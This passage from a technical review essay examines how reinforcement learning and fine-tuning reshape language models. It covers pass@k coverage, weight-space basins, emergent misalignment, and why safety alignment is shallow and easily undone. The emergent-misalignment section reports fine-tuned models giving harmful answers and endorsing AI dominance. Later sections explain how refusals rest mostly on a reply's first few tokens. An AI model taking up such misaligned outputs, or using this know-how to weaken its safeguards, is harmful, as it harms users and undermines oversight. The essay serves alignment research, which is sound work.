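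Results on a separate set of puzzles show how much the conclusion depends on the budget. In each pair of percentages, the first is the share of puzzles the starting model solved and the second is the share ProRL solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Largest budget | Result at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph of 20 points | 0% and 88% | 4,096 | 90% and 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% and 18% | 8,192 | 100% and 100% |
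| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% and 10% | 16,384 | 35% and 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% and 28% | 1,024 | 40% and 30% |

With one attempt, graph coloring looks like a new capability, since the starting model solves nothing and ProRL solves nearly everything. At 4,096 attempts, most of the gap is gone. Boxnet is a better candidate for real expansion, because ProRL's lead grows with the number of attempts and remains at 16,384. Wu and colleagues first had to clean up many of the starting model's answers, for instance by converting fractions to the expected notation. Otherwise, some of its failures would have been due only to formatting.

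Much of the gain from short training runs also seems to come from formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning, but the effect of formatting was larger.

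### Why coverage can fall while a model learns

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model learned nothing new. Suppose training draws eight answers per problem and one is right. The success rate is then around one in eight, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100 per cent. Further training on this problem can make the model more reliable, but it cannot raise pass@256. It can also concentrate probability on a few favored solutions, which can hurt performance on other problems.

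Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for twenty passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight of the model's sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

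This last result is surprising, because such problems give the model no successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR gets no useful signal from them and needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, to move the boundary. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the base model can never produce a correct answer. Chen and colleagues got a signal by penalizing all eight wrong answers, which pushes probability towards answers the model has not yet tried. Eight failures also don't show that the base model can never succeed. Even 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of 1 per cent, so the base model may already have had a small chance of solving many of the newly solvable problems.

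The full method, which gives most weight to problems without a success, raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of thirty. On three larger benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model. These results give much stronger support to the claim that RLVR need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve than to the claim that RLVR greatly expands that range.

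### Small improvements that add up

Reweighting can produce something that looks new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70 per cent raises the total to 16.8 per cent. To test the idea, they trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

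Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because the base model would fail the five-step problem in 128 attempts. But with a success rate of 0.24 per cent per attempt, the base model would have about a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and would almost certainly solve it in a few thousand. Their argument is stronger for longer problems. With ten steps, the same moderate improvement at each step is enough to raise the success rate from one in 169,000 to about one in 35, which would move a problem from beyond the largest sampling budget used for ProRL to well within an ordinary one.

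Such an improvement still relies on steps that the model can already attempt. *Select and Improve* (2026) first used SFT to teach some models to reason forwards from the given facts, some to reason backwards from the goal, and some to do either at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the models with both strategies to pick the better one for each type of problem. The models with only one strategy got better at longer problems but did not acquire the other strategy, and their accuracy stalled at about 60 per cent for forward reasoning and 50 per cent for backward reasoning.

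The newest experiments examine where in a response the change occurs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of it.

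These few choices were hard to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent. Multiplying all the base model's energies by four sharpens its whole distribution, favoring the responses that were already most likely. This recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the gain from training in three pairs of models on an easier benchmark, but it brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The reward had therefore supplied information about which unlikely choices were worth making that the base model's probabilities did not contain.

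Zhang and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base with the trained model's choices inserted | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found: the trained model's lead is gone by 256 attempts. Yet its choices helped the combination solve more problems than the trained model did alone. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Training can therefore have added something useful even when the trained and base models tie at pass@256. The trained model may have learned good choices but lost some of the variety it needed to use them on more problems.

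## Basins in weight space and why narrow training spreads

The experiments so far compared models' responses, but people who ask whether alignment training leaves a model in the "basin" that pretraining found are usually thinking of the weight landscape, where height is the loss on some dataset. A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss, and it is always defined for a particular dataset. A chat model's weights may lie near the bottom of a basin for ordinary text and on a steep slope for bad medical advice.

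### Flat basins and the free energy of a region

The curvature of a basin measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the bottom. If the right output equals the input, the two-weight network from earlier has a squared error of (w₁w₂ − 1)² on an input of 1. This loss is zero wherever the product of the weights is 1, including at weights of 1 and 1 and at weights of 2 and 0.5. The steepest curvature at the second point is about twice that at the first. The network gives the same outputs at both points, so curvature alone cannot explain generalization, although many researchers think that flatter regions lead to better generalization, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

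Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, replaces curvature with a measure of volume. It imagines a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior density φ(w) over the weights and updates it on *n* examples. The free energy of a region *U* of weights is

F(U) = −ln ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw,

where *L(w)* is the average loss per example and the integral runs over *U*. A lower free energy means that the learner ends up with more of its probability in that region. For large *n*, and under some technical conditions,

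F(U) ≈ n L(w₀) + λ ln n,

where w₀ is the best point in the region. The first term is the fit to the data. The second is a penalty for complexity, and λ is the local learning coefficient. It describes how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the minimum. The volume with a loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. For an ordinary bowl in two dimensions, λ is 1. For the tiny network it is 0.5, because one of the two directions is flat, and it is 0.5 at both of the points above.

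Suppose region A has a loss 0.05 higher per example than region B, but a λ that is 100 lower. With 5,000 examples, A's worse fit lowers its log probability relative to B by 250 nats, but its simplicity raises it by 852, so almost all the probability is in A. With 50,000 examples, these figures become 2,500 and 1,082, so almost all the probability is in B. The two effects balance at about 20,000 examples. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such a switch as the posterior jumping from one region of weights to another.

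The partition function in the post-training formula sums over responses for one fixed model, while the integral here sums over models for one fixed dataset. The two are easy to confuse because the algebra is the same. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* writes the free energy over all weights as the expected total training loss plus the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the KL-penalized objective with weights in place of responses.

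The meaning of "prior" also changes. One could center φ on the pretrained weights, so that regions far from them start with lower probability. But this penalty doesn't grow with *n*, while both terms in the formula do. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that the prior contributes only at constant order, though it can matter a good deal when *n* is small. With a few thousand fine-tuning examples, *n* may well be small enough for the prior to matter.

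Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of the loss. They tested its predictions on a network that moves a mouse around a small grid in search of cheese, which is often in the top-left corner. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while the estimate of λ rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages across 25 runs. Training can therefore stall at a simple policy before it reaches the intended one. If it had ended in the middle stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

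In the last stage, the estimate of λ drifted down although the mouse's behavior hardly changed. The weights were still moving towards a simpler version of the same policy, which no test of behavior would have revealed.

Ordinary training, however, follows gradients from one starting point rather than performing Bayesian updating. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the two an open challenge, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes the coefficient's connection with generalization outside the Bayesian setting as unknown. The mouse also started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. We can hypothesize from the free-energy formula that fine-tuning a language model tends to find solutions that are simple relative to its starting weights, but the evidence has to come from language models.

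### Emergent misalignment

In the best-studied case, discovered by accident, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists endorsements of AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny among the results. Broad bad behavior after training on narrowly harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

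A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give such advice and otherwise stay the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked why this doesn't happen, and set out to build this narrow model to compare it with the one that becomes broadly misaligned.

Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was harder than the researchers expected. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with less than that it learned neither the narrow behavior nor the general one properly. A KL penalty did work. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples for other subjects, such as finance, and penalized the model for departing from the original chat model only on those rewritten examples.

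| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The last row shows that a narrow solution exists. Its medical advice is as bad as the general solution's, so it isn't just a weaker version of that solution.

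Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general solution in each of three forms, all at the middle layer of a 48-layer model. One form was a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 1 and rank 32, which add a small trainable matrix to the frozen weights. For each form, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in several ways.

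To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the learned change at right angles to it, keeping the change's overall size the same. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level in all three forms.

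They also removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and kept training it on the same medical examples, and it became generally misaligned. This result is the most informative one about basins, because if the narrow solution had its own basin for the medical loss, the model should have stayed there unless the walls were too low. More probably, only the penalty was keeping the model narrow. Conversely, adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow.

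The general solution also caused about twice as much KL divergence from the chat model as the narrow solution did, on both medical and general questions, and it changed predictions on pretraining text more. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misalignment, a concept the model already represents well, may lie in a direction with unusually large downstream effects.

If the prior were centered on the chat model's weights, a small change that has low loss and tolerates noise would roughly correspond to low free energy. But Soligo and colleagues did not estimate a free energy or a learning coefficient, and they added noise only to the adapters, not to the rest of the network.

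Testing a model only by its answers can miss what it has learned. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, yet became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had learned the general solution, but the penalty kept its effects too small to see. The comparison uses models trained with a stronger penalty, for which scaling up the change did not cause misalignment.

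### Looking for a better-behaved solution

Perhaps the general solution is only the nearest one, and a different route through weight space would lead to a better one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find such a route by varying the learning rate. Raising the rate mid-training can move a model from one region of weight space to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down.

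They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss than the other but a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 24 questions from earlier work, they found gaps of 16 to 17 points, but these turned out to be sampling noise and shrank with more questions. On 320 questions about harmful requests, the largest gap was 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness. Higher training loss correlated strongly with better alignment on those 320 questions (0.84), meaning that the runs that behaved better had mostly learned less.

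The *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* experiments covered 29 schedules, but only one model, one dataset and LoRA training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. The result is consistent with the work of Soligo and colleagues, who could reach the narrow solution only by changing the objective. A schedule changes the path training takes but not the objective, so if the narrow solution has a higher loss on the training data, there was little reason to expect a schedule to reach it.

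### Whether pretraining made the general solution easy

Soligo and colleagues think their result raises the larger question of why language models come out of pretraining with such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment. This wording implies that the representation comes from pretraining, which the experiment doesn't establish. Training reliably reaches the general solution, but that solution could be easy to reach because of the loss function, the examples or earlier post-training.

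Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model has a lower loss on bad medical advice than a specialist that gives bad advice only on medical questions. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the specialist needs a gate, something like "if this is medical", and that the loss rises sharply when the gate misfires. Suppose the gate works 98 per cent of the time. If the specialist gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when the gate works and 0.001 when it misfires, its average loss is 0.24. A generally misaligned model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 every time has a loss of 0.22. One critic replied that the gate should rarely misfire, because models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could lean towards "yes" in doubtful cases. The critic suggested instead that a simple policy becomes good at its task sooner than a complicated one. When the work was discussed,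 nobody had yet measured which answers account for the difference in loss.

Another objection was that GPT-4o wrote the training examples under a short instruction asking for subtle misalignment. A model trained on them might learn the behavior described by that instruction more easily than a conditional rule, which would take a longer instruction to express. The same researcher reported that models learn changes of personality from much less data than arbitrary conditions, such as answering well only when the prompt contains a password. If so, part of the effect Soligo and colleagues measured arises because models learn unconditional behaviors more easily than conditional ones, which has little to do with misalignment.

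That advantage doesn't fully explain why the harm spread to topics like world domination, which don't appear in the medical data. A model that had simply learned to give bad answers everywhere could have given wrong dates and recipes that don't work instead. The chat model's weights already connected harmful medical advice with other kinds of harm, and only that connection needs to be explained by earlier training.

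Soligo and colleagues started from a chat model, so its earlier training included post-training. Safety training might itself have tied many kinds of harm together by teaching the model to refuse them all. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues mention evidence from Betley's group that this isn't the full explanation, because emergent misalignment also seemed to arise in a pretrained model. Zhang and Weckauff's own comparison suggests that pretraining plays a modest role. They scored the pretrained model and the narrowly trained ones on the same questions, and the harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between questions.

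Activations were better predictors. The internal states of either the pretrained model or the chat model, recorded as it read each question, explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the narrowly trained model's answers would later be. So the earlier model partly determines where misalignment will show up. The narrow dataset also matters, because different datasets produced different patterns of scores from the same starting model.

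Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) emphasize the data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the chat model's activations from before narrow training to measure how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the center of the narrow training prompts. Prompts closer to the center got more harmful answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from the best layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. Their other tests don't depend on it. For instance, changing the format of a dataset but not its content, such as by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

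Li, Dai and colleagues also found that "general misalignment" does not always correspond to the same direction in a model's activation space. Earlier work had extracted nearly the same direction from models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They confirmed this for medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. If pretraining had left a single easy route to misalignment, the medical and insecure-code directions should have matched.

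Li, Dai and colleagues also reject the idea that narrow training switches a model to an evil persona, because models told to be evil in a system prompt show no consistent effect of distance. This result doesn't rule the idea out. The system prompt is present in every conversation, so there is no reason for its effect to fade with distance. Narrow training could still make such a persona more likely in some contexts than in others.

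Askin and colleagues found a similar dependence on data with a grid of three topics and four tasks. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to become a bad finance tutor than a bad medical critic. The team also pretrained a small model on an artificial language. A larger share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining increased the later spread across topics from 7 to 15 per cent for the hardest task, but barely affected it for the easiest. Each task had two equally valid answers and the "misaligned" label was arbitrary, so some spread occurs even when the model has no concept of harm.

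The fact that training finds this solution therefore only partly supports the conclusion that pretraining is responsible for it. The links between kinds of harm must come from the starting model, and probably largely from pretraining. But how broadly the model changes also depends on the format and task of the examples, and on the fact that nothing in them rewards restraint elsewhere.

### What post-training does to weight matrices

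Comparing weight matrices before and after post-training might seem a more direct way to judge how deep the change is. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. Applied to an input, the matrix first rotates it, then stretches it along each axis by a factor called a singular value, and then rotates the result. (Some of these "rotations" may include a reflection.)

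He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, report two regularities. Post-training multiplies nearly all the singular values by the same factor α, and it turns the input and output axes by nearly the same rotation *Q*:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, α was between 0.90 and 0.91 for every type of matrix after instruction tuning. It was about 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.999 in Qwen2.5-14B. The main exception was one attention matrix in models trained on long reasoning, where α was about 1.4. Between two Qwen models with different pretraining, α averaged 0.63 to 0.73 and varied much more from layer to layer.

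They tested the formula by rebuilding models from its parts. When they replaced the singular values of the instruction-tuned Qwen model with rescaled ones from its base model, its accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed at about 85 per cent. Using singular values from the other pretrained model reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices, but applying the other side's rotation there restored it to 84.5 per cent. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) separately reports that singular values stayed nearly fixed while their axes rotated.

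The regularities don't establish He and Cao's conclusion that post-training reorients what pretraining built and that pretraining sets the ceiling on capability, because a rotation can be a drastic change. Take a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Rotating both sets of axes by 90 degrees gives a matrix that doubles the second coordinate and leaves the first alone. The singular values are still 2 and 1, and the formula holds exactly with α = 1, yet the strongest direction has become the weakest. He and Cao hold that the rotations carry the meaning of what post-training teaches, so the stable singular values provide little information about how much the model learned.

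The matched rotations may be a by-product of small weight changes. *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II* (2026) proves that if a layer stays close to its original weights, and the shared rotation doesn't mix directions with very different singular values, then the input and output rotations must nearly agree. If this explains the pattern, the pattern is evidence that the weights moved only a short distance. That fits the idea that post-training stays near the pretrained solution, although a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behavior.

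Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random noise of the same size as a real update to a model's weight matrices. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60 to 5 per cent, but the effective rank of the matrices, a measure of how many directions they use, barely changed. This weakens other researchers' argument that post-training is superficial because it barely changes effective rank.

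Looking at the update itself, instead of the whole matrix, avoids this problem, but structure in the update is not specific to alignment training. In a small Qwen model, the strongest direction of an SFT update held 4.2 per cent of its squared size, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise, so the update clearly had structure. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave 4.0 per cent, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with its words in random order gave 9.0 per cent. Swapping half of the preference labels at random left the model nothing to learn about preferences, yet the DPO updates had almost the same shape as with real labels. Only comparing the directions of the updates, including their signs, distinguished the two kinds of update.

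## How easily alignment is undone, and why

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new examples are harmless. The energy formula does not imply the common explanation that the pretrained model survives underneath the aligned one and pulls it back toward its earlier behavior, though this explanation sounds plausible if alignment training only adds an energy to the one from pretraining.

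### What the formula predicts

A second round of training with rewards of the same size but opposite sign, −r, would exactly undo the first if it used the first round's model as its reference and kept β the same. It would add back the r/β that the first round subtracted from each energy. In the poem example, the energies of flattery, frank criticism and insults would return from 0, −1 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2.

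The KL cost can differ between the two directions.

| Change in a behavior's probability | Cost of the change | Cost of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 90% | 3.82 nats | 2.22 nats |
| 10% to 90% | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |
| 1% to 99.9% | 4.59 nats | 6.78 nats |

The return is the easier step in the first row and the harder step in the last. In both rows, leaving the more extreme state is harder. The order of the states doesn't matter, so under the formula, pretraining has no advantage from having happened earlier.

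The number of samples needed to find the old behavior follows the same pattern. A model that gives frank criticism in 90 per cent of replies flatters or insults in the other tenth, so reinforcement learning could soon sample the old behavior and reward it. At 99.9 per cent, the old behavior appears only once in a thousand replies. By this measure, heavier alignment training should be harder to undo.

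The formula also doesn't imply that an aligned model would drift back towards the base model by itself. If developers dropped the reward and kept a KL penalty towards the base model, training would lead back to it, but only because they had chosen it as the reference. Explaining why alignment is easily undone therefore requires a further assumption, for instance about the weights, the data or the part of a response that alignment training changes.

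### Elasticity as a further premise

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim that an aligned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution when someone fine-tunes it further. They call this elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, and rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model returns to it faster.

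Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A text with a probability of 1/8 can be stored in 3 bits, and in general a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. They write every response as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a branching tree, with a probability at the end of each branch. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. When it learns from several datasets, the probabilities in its tree are averages over the datasets, weighted by their sizes.

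The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes roughly |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as that of D₁. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence from each dataset corresponds to the stretch.

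The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem is the assumption that the model learns from all three datasets together, so that their order doesn't matter. This assumption makes alignment easy to lose, but it can also make alignment hard to achieve. Suppose the pretraining data contain a million replies to poems, 1 per cent of them frank, and alignment adds 10,000 replies that are all frank. A model fitted to the combined data would be frank about 2 per cent of the time. Real alignment training has a much larger effect, partly because it comes last.

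There is also a problem with the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues define their normalized compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so an increase means better compression, but they interpret it as worse. Under their assumptions, differentiating their formula directly, with D₃ close to zero, gives

|D₁| × (rate of change for D₁) + |D₂| × (rate of change for D₂) = 0.

The two rates must therefore have opposite signs, but in the theorem both are positive. The proof gets this result by dropping a term as large as the one it keeps. In the corrected version, unrelated new data make the pretraining text slightly harder to compress and the alignment data slightly easier, because the new data even out a mixture that was mostly pretraining text. The speed of change is still inversely related to dataset size, but this no longer implies that further training damages alignment,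 so the case for elasticity rests on the experiments.

### The test of resistance

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues asked whether it is easier to move a model backwards along its training path than forwards. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. They then collected responses from each checkpoint and trained the others on them. Training checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's responses is a step forwards, and the reverse is a step backwards. They took a lower training loss to mean an easier step.

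The experiment covered three Llama models and three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the safe responses in BeaverTails. The step back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the size of the gap varied greatly.

| Model and dataset | Checkpoints | Loss, step back | Loss, step forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
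| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 2 13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Ji and colleagues report no error bars, so gaps as small as the last two may be noise. A consistent result across 27 comparisons probably isn't noise, but it could have another cause. When a model learns from another model's responses, its expected loss has two parts:

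loss = entropy of the responses + KL(source‖learner).

The entropy measures how unpredictable the responses are, and no learner's loss can fall below it. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's responses have an entropy of 0.15 and the later checkpoint's have 0.19. If the KL divergence is 0.01 in both directions, the loss is 0.16 on the earlier checkpoint's responses and 0.20 on the later checkpoint's. Neither step is harder than the other, but the difference in loss looks like resistance. Ji and colleagues don't report a control for entropy. A simple one would be to subtract each checkpoint's loss on its own responses.

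The missing control could also have hidden part of a real effect. Samanta and colleagues found that SFT concentrates a model's answers on fewer options. If that happened here, the later checkpoint's responses would be more predictable, which would favor the step forwards. The experiment also compares only checkpoints that have gone through some fine-tuning, so a step from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 1 moves towards the base model but doesn't reach it.

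### The test of rebound

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few words of a review and measured how often its continuation was positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but those scores fell faster and ended lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. A second task, on the safety of replies in conversation, showed the same pattern.

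Ji and colleagues explain the fast drop by the model's distance from its pretraining distribution, and the slower decline by how close it has come to returning. Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters fit this account, since the larger ones dropped faster at first and more slowly later. So did TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The pattern also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, and with DPO as the second stage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and extends it from whole datasets to individual training samples. It describes deeper alignment as a larger deviation that creates a stronger restoring force.

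The most surprising result is that the more positive models ended lower. The energy formula does not predict this, because the same negative reward would subtract the same amount from every model's log-odds, so a model that started ahead would stay ahead. A simple spring model does not predict it either. If two identical springs return slowly through thick oil, the one stretched further moves faster but never overtakes the other. One possible explanation is that 10,000 positive reviews also teach a model how to write reviews. It could then need fewer negative examples, because it would have little left to learn except the opposite sentiment.

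The second dataset also pushed the models in the opposite direction from the first, so it could have changed them even without any pull from pretraining. Ji and colleagues reversed the order, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and found the same pattern. A pull towards a neutral pretrained model could produce this result in both orders, but so could a tendency for the most recent data to override earlier data. A better test would be to fine-tune the models on text unrelated to sentiment and check whether their scores moved towards the base model's score.

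*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), offers another explanation for the TinyLlama trend. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower afterwards than the one with 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better base model. To find out why, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

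If longer pretraining makes weights more sensitive to any change, fine-tuning on a few negative reviews would move a heavily pretrained model further, whatever the direction of the change, even without a restoring force. The result also fits poorly with the idea that more pretraining data make a stiffer spring. A stiffer spring should protect what the model learned in pretraining, but here fine-tuning damaged it more. However, Springer and colleagues did not test elasticity, and they saw no such decline in final performance in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

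### Training that changes only the first few tokens

Alignment could also be easy to undo because it changes little of each response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue.

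| Opening words | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned that a response that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely, and Qi and colleagues found evidence that it does. In a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

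They trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals rarely write one that starts by complying and then changes course. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely rewarded or penalized for what it writes after a different opening.

Reweighting predicts the same result. The formula behind ETS weights each next piece of a response by the average of exp(r/β) over its completions. Once the opening has determined the reward, this average is the same for every next piece and cancels out. The optimal model then continues exactly as the reference model would, so even perfect KL-penalized training would be shallow if the reward depended only on the opening.

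Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, extends this argument to training itself. Each finished response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and the expected score, given the tokens so far, can change with each new token. Young defines the harm information of a position as the average squared change in that expectation at that position. Summed over all positions, these values equal the variance of the harm score.

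For example, suppose half of all replies open with a refusal and are harmless. Of the others, 80 per cent are harmful, and whether a reply is harmful becomes clear at the fiftieth token. The variance of the harm score is 0.24, of which 0.16 comes from the opening and 0.08 from the fiftieth token. If training reduces non-refusing openings to 1 per cent, the variance from the fiftieth token falls to 0.0016, although non-refusing replies are as likely to be harmful as before.

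Young proves that a position's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information, so positions after the outcome is settled contribute nothing. For weak training, the KL divergence at each position is also at most proportional to its harm information. Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment", however well the optimization works. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Training on the first token can change the model's behavior at the hundredth, even if the hundredth contributes nothing to the gradient.

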